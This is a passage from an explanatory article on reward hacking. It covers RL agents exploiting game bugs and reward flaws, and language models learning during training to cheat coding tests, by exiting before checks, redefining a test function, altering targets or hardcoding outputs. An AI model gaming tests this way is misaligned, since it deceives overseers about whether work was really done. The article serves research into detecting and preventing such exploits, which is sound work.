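| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
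| COVID | Cost to health too small | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of nine cases. In four of those, it fell sharply at a particular network size, where the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a *phase transition*.

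The clearest example involves cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which can earn a higher reward. Suppose nine cars on the motorway could drive at 25 metres per second, but all ten would have to drive at 20 if a tenth car merged. Merging gives an average speed of 20. Stopping the tenth car gives $(9 \times 25 + 0)/10 = 22.5$, even though that car never completes its commute.

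The other cases are less clearly failures. In the epidemic task, larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. The true reward was lower because it also included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk by giving more insulin. At the paper's prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. The extra insulin cost more than it saved, but many patients would still prefer the larger network's treatment.

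A designer who compared the proxy and true rewards in advance might not have predicted these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 episodes, once very early in training and once when the proxy reward was at its highest. The correlation was usually positive both times, even where the true reward later fell. Only the average-speed proxy for merging had a negative correlation.

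The table also doesn't show an exploit in one version of Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and earned more points, so the case counts as a "No". But some agents triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they survived without flying anywhere. Pan and colleagues don't say how many agents did this or how large their networks were, so it's unclear from their trend whether greater capability made the bug easier or harder to find.

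### Capability is not the same as exploration

Pan and colleagues ran three smaller tests to check that network size wasn't a special case. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, then the true reward fell. The table lists "No" for this proxy, so longer training caused harm that a larger network hadn't.

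In the traffic task, each acceleration was rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. Finer rounding lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly constant. More accurate infection data in the COVID task had a similar but weaker effect. In both tasks, the agents moved to strategies that scored about the same on the proxy and worse on what the designer wanted, rather than finding a higher-scoring exploit.

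None of the tests directly varied how widely the agents explored. Finer rounding comes closest, because it gives the agent accelerations it couldn't choose before. The network-size result has at least three possible explanations. Small networks may have been unable to represent a policy that stops the right cars at the right time. Agents with small networks may rarely have tried stopping, since action noise tends to make a car speed up and slow down rather than stand still. Or they may have tried stopping but failed to learn that it increased their reward.

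The third explanation deserves some weight because Pan and colleagues always made the critic, the network that estimates future reward, the same size as the policy. A larger critic could make more accurate estimates from the same experience. In hide-and-seek, limiting the critic's inputs stopped the agents' progress without changing how they explored. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to record how often the small networks stopped a car during training.

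To test methods for detecting misbehaviour, the study's team also collected 74 trained policies from five of the flawed traffic and COVID tasks, and one of the three researchers labelled 38 of them (51%) problematic. That share is a poor estimate of how often a typical training run goes wrong, because the team produced the policies by varying network size on proxies they already knew to be flawed, judged each policy against the others, and dropped the ambiguous ones.

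### What random networks can already do

A strategy that looks sophisticated may be common among untrained networks. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested this while comparing a simple genetic algorithm with established learning algorithms on 13 Atari games. The networks had over four million weights. In each generation, the genetic algorithm kept the best 20 of about 1,000 networks as parents and made the next generation by adding a little random noise to copies of them. It also carried over the best network unchanged.

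To check whether this selection helped, they compared the genetic algorithm with pure random search, which draws networks at random and reports the best. The genetic algorithm scored higher in every game, but random search beat DQN, a well-known reinforcement-learning algorithm, in Frostbite, Skiing and Venture. Random search also beat OpenAI's evolution strategy in Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing, and it beat A3C in six games.

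Such and colleagues don't report how many random networks they tried. They gave random search about a billion frames of play and capped the genetic algorithm's episodes at 20,000 frames. If each random network played one episode under the same cap, they tried at least 50,000 networks, and more in games where a bad player dies early.

The genetic algorithm's first generation gives a better idea of how rare the good networks are, because it consists of 1,000 random networks that selection hasn't yet touched. In both Skiing and Venture, the best network in the typical run already beat DQN's final score, averaged over 30 games. If a batch of 1,000 has an even chance of containing such a network, the proportion $p$ satisfies

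$$1-(1-p)^{1000} = 0.5$$

which gives $p \approx 0.0007$, or about one network in 1,400. With only five runs per game, this is a rough figure, but it is far from one in a million.

Frostbite shows how random weights can produce a sequence of moves that looks unlikely. The player jumps between rows of drifting ice to build an igloo, and earns a large reward for entering it once it is finished. One random network made 17 jumps down and up the rows, avoided the enemies, completed the igloo and went straight in. If each jump were an independent choice between two options, the chance of getting all 17 right would be one in 131,072, and an Atari joystick offers 18 actions. Parameter noise has an advantage over action noise here because a network doesn't choose each move independently. If its weights happen to make it jump down near the top of the screen and up near the bottom, that one accident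 can produce most of the sequence.

That network's median score over 200 games with varied starts was 3,170, compared with DQN's average of 797, so it wasn't just replaying a lucky sequence. The result was unusual even for random search, whose median best score in Frostbite was 1,164.

These were legitimate ways to play, so the experiment doesn't measure how rare exploits are. It does weaken the argument that undirected search can't find complex exploits. Such a search might find one that takes 17 well-timed moves, because its odds depend on drawing a network that makes those moves. In other games the random networks played poorly. The best scored 1,197 in Asterix, where A3C scored 22,140, and 503 in Seaquest, where DQN scored 5,861.

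Running the genetic algorithm six times longer raised its score in every game. The score roughly tripled in Kangaroo, from 3,790 to 11,254, but rose only from 798 to 850 in Seaquest and from 60 to 80 in Enduro. Scores stayed low in those last two games, where the Freiburg search had also stalled. Longer runs helped much only where small changes to a good network could still improve it.

### When wider exploration leads to the intended goal

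The same team compared different kinds of search in a maze. A simulated robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line through the walls. Heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end, and every route out lowers the score at first.

The genetic algorithm, trained on this score, got stuck in the dead end, as did DQN. A close relative of A3C got stuck elsewhere. In 8 of 10 runs, OpenAI's evolution strategy couldn't even get reliably through an earlier narrow corridor. The team attributes this to the strategy optimising the average score of its altered copies. If a few copies get through and the rest crash into the walls, the average doesn't reward going further.

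They then gave the genetic algorithm a different aim, called *novelty search*, which ignored the reward and favoured robots that finished far from where earlier robots had finished. This version explored the whole maze and reached the goal. The team gave both versions the same number of trials, so the improvement came from changing how the algorithm explored.

Wider exploration helped because the intended solution scored more than the dead end. Some looping behaviour in games is probably similar. Pan and colleagues mention agents in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist that repeat a loop for small rewards although better strategies exist. A wider search could get those agents out of the loop. But if the exploit scores more than the intended solution, as circling did in CoastRunners, a wider search is more likely to find the exploit, and switching to the intended solution would lower the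 score.

### The bugs in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge provides the best evidence on what happens when exploration improves. In this game, the player moves through underground rooms, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. Rewards are so far apart that uniformly random actions earn one only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018).

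Several new search methods got much further than earlier agents, and two of them ran into bugs. The most recent case is in Mhammedi and Cohan's *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026). Their method plays 128 copies of the game at once, in four groups, using mostly random moves. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the position of the surviving copy in its group with the highest score so far. If scores are tied, the program chooses the least familiar position.

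During this search they found a bug that they say nobody had documented. In one room of each level, the player can jump from a rope towards a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. A player who touches the platform while carrying a key loses the key and gains a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat the trick forever without finishing the level.

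Mhammedi and Cohan's selection rule would have spread this exploit quickly. A copy that earned the extra reward would move to the top of its group. At the next synchronisation, the program would move every group with a lower score to that copy's position. In the Q\*bert search, by contrast, a single winning copy contributed about 8% of one update. Mhammedi and Cohan blocked the exploit with a program that recognised the room and the jump, and treated any copy that earned the reward this way as dead. They don't say how many runs had found it before then.

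In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) ran the search 100 times for 1.2 billion frames each. The search identified situations by a tiny, blurred picture of the screen. The agent finished the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those, the highest-scoring sequence of moves used a bug called the *treasure room curse*.

The treasure room is the last room of a level, and the game normally moves the player on after a short time. A particular sequence of actions lets the player stay indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Players already knew about this bug, though it was obscure. Exploiting it was the best result in 89% of the runs that finished the level (95% confidence interval roughly 79% to 95%) and in 51% of all 100 runs.

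Earlier learners had almost no chance to find this exploit because the bug is in the treasure room, which they rarely or never reached. Standard algorithms without an exploration bonus failed to finish the first level even with up to 22 billion frames, and one method with such a bonus finished it in 10% of its runs. Limited exploration had kept the exploit out of reach, and a better search removed that limit.

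### Better exploration with fewer exploits

A second version of Go-Explore searched more effectively, and its highest-scoring sequences used the exploit less often. The researchers gave it more information about the game: the player's position, the room, the level, and where the player had picked up any keys. Over 50 runs, it found 238 rooms on average, compared with 35 for the first version, and every run finished at least seven levels. None of the 50 highest-scoring sequences used the treasure room curse, though by the $3/N$ rule the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

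Some of these runs did trigger the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues write that the runs spent less time on it because the program was more likely to explore from the highest level reached so far. A player under the curse can't leave the treasure room, so the program turned to other players who had moved on, and their scores eventually passed the cursed player's score.

This comparison changed both how the program described situations and how it chose between them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. It does show that an exploit can be easy to find and still drop out of the final result if the search finds something better. In the first version, only one run in 100 finished the second level, so the search rarely found a better option than the gems in the treasure room.

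The archive probably made the problem worse in that version. When Go-Explore finds a higher-scoring route to a situation, it replaces the stored route and resets some of the counters that make it less likely to choose situations it has already tried many times. Each extra gem could therefore give the program a higher-scoring route to a familiar picture of the treasure room and make it more likely to start from there again. Ecoffet and colleagues don't describe this loop, but it follows from their rules.

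Encouraging exploration without changing the reward may only delay an exploit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports such a delay in language models trained on small grid games when their prompts told them to explore.

### Starting from the middle of the game

Salimans and Chen also avoided most of the search problem by changing where episodes began. They recorded one human playthrough that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind mistakes. Training started near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of the episodes matched or beat the human score from that point on, the program moved the start a little earlier, and it repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning.

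They explain the speedup with a simple example, a walk along a cliff. As in the grid with the chest, random play needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to find a reward that comes only after $N$ correct moves. If training starts one move from the end and gradually moves the starting point back, the agent needs about $N$ steps to learn each of the $N$ moves, or $N^2$ in total. For $N=20$, that is roughly a million steps compared with 400.

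The trained agent scored 74,500. Nearly nine minutes into its game, it used a key that had reappeared after the player took it, and continued by a different route from the human's. Salimans and Chen call this a feature of the game that they hadn't known about, although it can look like an exploit of a bug. Mhammedi and Cohan agree that it is a feature, and point out that some levels require the player to use the first room's key more than once.

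Starting late made this key easier to find. The key returns only after enough time has passed, so an agent that always started at the beginning would first have to survive for minutes. An agent that starts from a later saved moment in the recording can skip that wait and try different moves from there. The training rewarded points rather than imitation, so nothing kept the agent on the human's route.

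Saved positions help with the treasure room in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent reaches the room in one episode out of 10,000 and triggers the bug in one visit out of 100. If every episode starts at the beginning, the agent needs a million episodes on average to trigger the bug. If the program can save the agent's position on its first visit and restart from there, the average falls to 10,000 episodes plus 100 short attempts.

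The two methods explore different parts of the game. Go-Explore saves positions wherever its random moves take it. Training from a demonstration keeps the search near one human route, so it can reveal surprises along that route but will probably miss a bug in a room the human never entered. Salimans and Chen's result also comes from a single training run. It took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and they lacked the resources to repeat it to see how often an agent would learn to use the key.

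Later agents made greater use of the same feature. Mhammedi and Cohan trained policies on the routes their search had found, and some of the highest-scoring policies walked back and forth between the first room and its neighbour, waiting for the key. The game's rules allow this, but someone who rewards points as a measure of exploration may not want it. Any count of exploits depends on how the researchers classify cases like this.

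### What a list of exploits leaves out

Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the DeepMind article on specification gaming, keeps a public list of examples, from which the article drew its 60 or so cases. The list is good evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of system and take many forms. Designers can also use it to learn about particular mistakes, such as rewarding height when the goal is stacking.

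Like the anecdotes from digital evolution, the list leaves out runs without an exploit, so it can't show how often exploits occur. A single entry could represent one strange run out of a thousand or something like the treasure room curse, which dominated 51 runs out of 100. The list also leaves out exploits that nobody notices, and researchers probably count those runs as successes. QR-DQN's unexplained score in Q\*bert might be an example.

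The number of entries is the product of several unknowns:

$$\text{entries} = \text{experiments} \times \text{share with an exploit} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share reported}$$

The length of a list of exploits doesn't show how common exploits are. A list of 60 could come from 600 experiments if 20% had an exploit and researchers noticed half of those and reported every one they noticed. It could also come from 60,000 experiments if 10% had an exploit and researchers noticed 10% of those and reported 10% of the ones they noticed. A growing list doesn't by itself show that stronger search finds more exploits, because researchers also run more experiments than they used to and are more likely to look for exploits and report them.

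### How to count the runs that find nothing

A proper study would fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them, including failures. It would change only the method of exploration between groups and keep the reward, the network and the number of frames the same. For each run, it would record:

- whether the agent ever reached the situation where the exploit is possible, as 57 of the Go-Explore runs did
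- the first episode in which any agent or altered copy used the exploit
- whether the final policy still used it
- how much reward the steps leading to it earned
- the total number of episodes and frames.

The second and third items separate finding an exploit from keeping it, which isn't possible with the published Q\*bert scores. Recording them requires an automatic detector, because nobody can watch millions of episodes. Mhammedi and Cohan had already built one for the rope bug. If it had logged each detection and let the game continue, they could have measured how often their 100 runs found the exploit. A detector only detects exploits that someone has already thought of, so the researchers would also have to watch a random sample of episodes.

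The calculation has to include the runs that found nothing. If $k$ runs find the exploit, and run $i$ plays $N_i$ episodes before it finds it or stops, the estimated chance per episode is

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{\sum_i N_i}$$

Suppose ten runs have a limit of a million episodes each. Four find the exploit, after 200,000, 400,000, 500,000 and 900,000 episodes, and six never do. If we count each successful run only up to its discovery, the total is eight million episodes, so the estimated chance of finding the exploit is one in two million per episode. Using only the four successful runs would give one in 500,000, which is four times too high. The method assumes that the chance stays the same throughout training, so the study should also show when the discoveries happened.

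Such a study needs more runs than most researchers do. Reliably distinguishing a search that finds an exploit in 10% of runs from one that finds it in 30% takes about 60 runs of each. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) applies part of this design to language models, giving each model 20 sequences of games with a known hack and recording when the model first uses the hack. For agents trained from scratch, the computation needed depends heavily on the method. The first version of Go-Explore took about 11 hours on one 22-core machine to finish the first level, in the runs that managed it, so 60 runs of each kind would be feasible for many laboratories, but not if each run took two weeks on 128 graphics processors.

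## Does the exploration limit hold back agents built on language models?

The Q\*bert network and the hide-and-seek agents started with random weights, and the CoastRunners agent presumably did too. A language model has already learned from a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, including code, game guides and accounts of cheating. It may therefore already be able to use a strategy that random play would almost never produce.

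### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. The person becomes more likely to do the same again. This doesn't require the person to think about reward, and reward can't strengthen a thought that never occurred.

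He contrasts this with *value iteration*, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state. It repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V_k(s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The calculation covers every state, including those the agent has never visited, so a huge reward far away gradually raises the estimates of all the states that lead to it. In Turner's example, the reward is a drug on the other side of the world, and after enough updates the agent sets off to get it. A policy-gradient learner has no such table of estimates, so it would have to take the drug before training could reinforce taking it.

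Turner thinks intelligence can make an agent even less likely to try such things. He imagines people training an AI to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a button to reward it when it does. If the AI cares about putting rubbish away, and understands that pressing the button for itself would change what it cares about, it has a reason to leave the button alone. He doesn't rule out the AI pressing it by accident early in training, and he advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can understand the effects of pressing it.

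He argues that training won't usually produce a *reward optimizer*, which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The classic exploits don't refute this claim about motives, because a boat can learn to circle without its network representing reward at all. But his premise, the exploration limit, applies more widely than his conclusion. It should hold for a cheat in a coding test as much as for a reward button.

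### Three replies

Some exploits are so close to ordinary work that a learner can hardly avoid trying them. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes several that arose while language models were being trained to solve maths problems, with another model grading their work. When the reward included the share of steps that the grader marked correct, the models split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with nine correct steps out of ten scores 0.9, and adding 20 trivial steps raises the score to 29/30, or 0.97. Because solutions already vary in length and each extra trivial step raises the score slightly, training can build up the exploit gradually. Under another scoring rule, the models put the whole solution into a single step, which scored a perfect 1/1.

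A second reply is that an agent that can reason doesn't have to find a strategy by chance. If it understands how a program will check its work, it can think of a way to fool the program and try it deliberately. Once the strategy succeeds, training can reinforce it. Turner's button example shows that reasoning can also limit exploration, because an agent that can foresee the result of an experiment can decide not to run it.

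The third reply is that developers can uncover exploits when they adjust training to help models find solutions to hard problems. These adjustments make the models try more varied answers, which can include exploits.

If the exploration limit matters, exploits that a model rarely produces should stay rare during training unless someone supplies them through hints or examples. If the replies are right, models should find exploits without that help, and their first attempts should look like small variations on honest work or like deliberate plans. Both sides expect an exploit to spread once the model uses it often enough, so a high final rate doesn't show which side is right.

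### What a language model starts with

The Python command `sys.exit(0)` stops a program and reports success. A program that runs it before the checks begin will pass a badly designed coding test. A system that chose each of the 11 characters at random from the 95 on a keyboard would type the command about once in $6\times10^{21}$ tries. A language model can already write it, because it appears in a lot of ordinary code. The model still has to use the command in the right place, but it doesn't have to learn to write it first, unlike the seekers in hide-and-seek, which had to learn to climb before they could surf.

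The training method can also make good use of a rare success. Many of these experiments use GRPO, a policy-gradient method in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and the group's mean reward $\mu$ serves as the baseline. The advantage of an answer with reward $q$ is then

$$a = \frac{q-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one answer out of 16 passes the tests by cheating and the rest fail. The cheating answer gets an advantage of 3.9, and each of the others gets −0.26. If ten of the others had passed honestly, the cheating answer would have got only 0.67. Training therefore strengthens a cheat almost six times as much on a problem the model can't otherwise solve.

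The exploration limit still applies to GRPO, which can't strengthen a cheat that appears in none of the 16 answers.

### Exploits that models found without examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. In its task, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can pass by solving the problem, by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test so that every answer passes. The reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate check, hidden from the model, records whether the answer is right.

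Two of the eight models trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. Nobody had shown them an exploit, so this is a clear case of discovery during training. The other six got better at the real task instead, which shows that an exploitable flaw in the test wasn't enough by itself to make a model cheat.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up cheating on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target to match a sum it could work out. This exploit is close to solving the problem honestly, since the model still writes a sum and fills in the problem file. The model could have first succeeded this way by miscopying the target. That is a guess, because Khalifa and colleagues don't describe the first cheating answers. It would explain why the model never rewrote the test, which it would have had little reason to touch while trying to solve the problem.

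In a much larger experiment, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tracked cheating through 325 training runs. Most runs used programming problems with a flaw in the test. The prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution, but didn't show the function or mention that the model could replace it. If the model wrote its own function with that name, the program ran the model's version, so the model could write one that passed any solution.

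Deng and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model and recorded the first training step at which at least half of the answers involved cheating. Models that cheated more before training didn't always reach that point sooner. With the same starting model, the number of steps depended on the learning rate, the number of attempts at each problem and the order of the problems.

The takeover came earlier with more attempts, as the exploration limit predicts. If a model cheats in one answer out of a thousand, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a cheat, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. But Deng and colleagues measured time in training steps, and the larger groups gave the model four times as many answers to learn from at each step. A takeover at an earlier step therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed fewer answers in total.

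The order of the problems affected when cheating took over, even though the exploit and the starting model stayed the same. The takeover came earlier when the easy problems were first than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct answers are rare and compete less with cheating. The GRPO arithmetic supports that explanation. With four orders they designed using a simulator, the takeover came 96.6% later on average than with four more standard orders.

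Some of the variation was due to chance. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the typical takeover time in five other runs with identical settings, their predictions were off by 24% on average.

Cheating may never have taken over in most runs with a lower learning rate, though Deng and colleagues don't say so directly. The simulator and the five-run method both predicted the takeover time for that setting with no error. Deng and colleagues count a run that never reaches 50% as reaching it at the last step, so we would expect perfect predictions if nearly every run, real or simulated, ended below 50%.

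A second version of the task gave the model a few example tests and rewarded any program that passed them. Before training, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common, while programs with the expected outputs written into them were much rarer. The rarer kind became dominant during training, so the most common failure beforehand would have been a poor predictor of the eventual one. The rarer kind may have had an advantage because it passes every time, while a faulty method passes only when the examples don't expose the fault.

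### Exploits that came from examples

Khalifa and colleagues also showed how a few examples can spread an exploit. They took models that hadn't learned to cheat and first trained them to imitate 15,599 answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept only answers that passed the test, which is common practice, but the cheating answers passed too. About 1.2% of the final set, roughly 190 answers, were cheats.

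The models still cheated on almost no problems when reinforcement learning began, so testing them just before then would have shown almost no sign of the later cheating. Those that went on to exploit the test learned to do so within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on over 96% of problems in the final evaluation.

The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in almost every case, while the smaller model trained only by reinforcement learning had changed the problem. The larger model seems to have learned a particular trick from the examples, as well as a greater tendency to cheat.

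Even so, the exploit didn't spread in every model. Llama3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed close to zero throughout, and the rates for Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether these low rates were due to too few examples of cheating, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama3.2-3B's cheating rate reached about 80% with all three sets. The 5% set contained 100 cheating answers, fewer than the original 190, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number. The extra honest answers in the larger original set may have made it easier for the model to learn to answer honestly instead of cheating.

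### Hints and documents

Models can also learn about exploits by reading about them. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute by repeating a 2025 experiment from Anthropic with openly available models. Their programming tests had three known weaknesses. A model could exit before the checks, make every comparison come out as equal, or change the test report to say "passed". They found that using very hard problems made cheating more consistent. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the problems they chose.

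In one version, the prompt described the exploits in plain English and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most training settings, though one run of the larger Olmo model learned to use them and then stopped.

In the other version, the models learned about the exploits from training on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers instead of from the prompt. This training mostly didn't make them more likely to cheat unless a prompt gently encouraged it. During the reinforcement learning that followed, both Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their runs, while both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did not. When the researchers also put the description back in the prompt, all the models learned to cheat.

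The GPT-OSS result is good evidence that knowing about an exploit doesn't guarantee trying it. Golechha and colleagues also started with finished versions of GPT-OSS but early versions of Olmo, from before its developers had trained it to be an assistant. OpenAI's earlier training may have made its models less likely to cheat.

The researchers also had to increase exploration before the document-trained models learned the exploits. They raised the number of attempts at each problem and the limit on how far one update can increase the probability of a choice. A low limit especially holds back rare choices. With a limit of 20%, for example, a choice with a probability of 0.1% can rise only to about 0.12% in one update. This supports the claim that developers can overcome the exploration limit, but it also shows that the limit held back models that had already read about the exploits.

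These experiments gave the models the exploits through the prompt, the documents or both. They therefore show how well each kind of help works, but not how often the models would have found the exploits on their own.

### When the exploit stayed rare

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the AI research group EleutherAI tried to get models to cheat on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. The problem descriptions contained clues disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. The team tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, but the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

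In one run, the gap between the faulty checker's reward and a secure checker's reward grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the cheating, because many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the faulty checker had missed.

Qwen3 models started cheating in the SimHack runs but not here, and one likely reason is that there are more kinds of exploit here. In the main SimHack task, the same trick worked on every problem, so what the model learned from one success helped it on the next. Here, 26 kinds of exploit are spread across 750 problems, so a trick that works once may be useful on only about one problem in 26. EleutherAI suspects that learning to cheat on one problem tends not to make Qwen3 more likely to cheat on others.

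A further test by EleutherAI measured whether models could find exploits and whether they used them without being asked. The models were trained on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen usually didn't try, even though it could find many of them, and used them in less than 5% of cases.

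GPT-OSS was the less resistant family here, but in the UK experiment it was the family that failed to learn from documents. So it would be unwise to call a whole family resistant based on one experiment.

### How rare is too rare?

The company Prime Intellect planted an arbitrary exploit to measure how an exploit's starting frequency affects its spread. In the company's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word, which the prompt didn't mention. Each run had 100 steps, with a batch size of 128.

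| Rewarded word | Share of answers at the start | Steps until half the answers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe, and that rare exploits take longer to learn but can still be learned. The table supports this only down to the frequency of "Tuesday", which wasn't very rare. At its starting frequency, the word would appear about 20 times in a run of 12,800 answers even if the model learned nothing. An exploit that started at one in a million would have only a 1.3% chance of appearing at least once in a run of that length. Prime Intellect itself says that the model must sometimes produce the exploit at the start.

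The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of occurrences in 640 answers, or five batches. If the sample was that size, "Tuesday" appeared only once, and its true frequency could be anywhere from about one in 25,000 to one in 115. The data show clearly that common words spread faster, but they can't give a reliable formula for rare ones.

In further runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the model for using the word "silver" and varied the difficulty of the writing task. In one version, the model earned the task reward only if it satisfied every rule, which it almost never did, and half of its answers contained "silver" after 38 steps. In another, the task reward rose as the model satisfied more of seven rules, and "silver" took 77 steps to reach half of the answers. As in the experiments with hard programming problems, the exploit spread faster when doing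 the task properly offered little extra reward.

### Accidents before plans

If models discover exploits by reasoning about them, their first exploits should follow some thought about cheating. EleutherAI checked this in another experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team trained the model to imitate examples of some kinds of exploit and tested it on other kinds during training.

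At the first checkpoint, the model produced two successful exploits in around 10,000 attempts. The rate rose to 6.6% at checkpoint 44 and 61% at checkpoint 228. The team searched the reasoning behind the successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". They found no such words in 35 of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, but in only 32 of the 192 at checkpoint 44.

EleutherAI says the early exploits looked accidental and the later ones deliberate. That fits the first reply to Turner better than the second, because the model first reached many exploits through ordinary attempts at the problem, and explicit planning became common later. The more complicated exploits also tended to appear later, and some may have needed a plan. Searching for particular words is a crude test, since a model can plan to cheat without using them. The model was learning from examples of exploits,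 so reinforcement learning might produce a different order.

The tendency to cheat can carry over to new tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model that had much more reinforcement learning. On identical tasks, V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that calls the comparison suggestive and warns that such rates depend heavily on the test. The two models may also differ in other ways that affect cheating.

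If those rates held at the start of a new round of training, the first model would need about 170 attempts on average to produce an exploit, and the second about seven. The Freiburg team started each Q\*bert run with a new random network, so nothing learned in one run could help the next. Developers often build a new language model by training an existing one further, so an exploit learned in one round can make others easier to find in the next.
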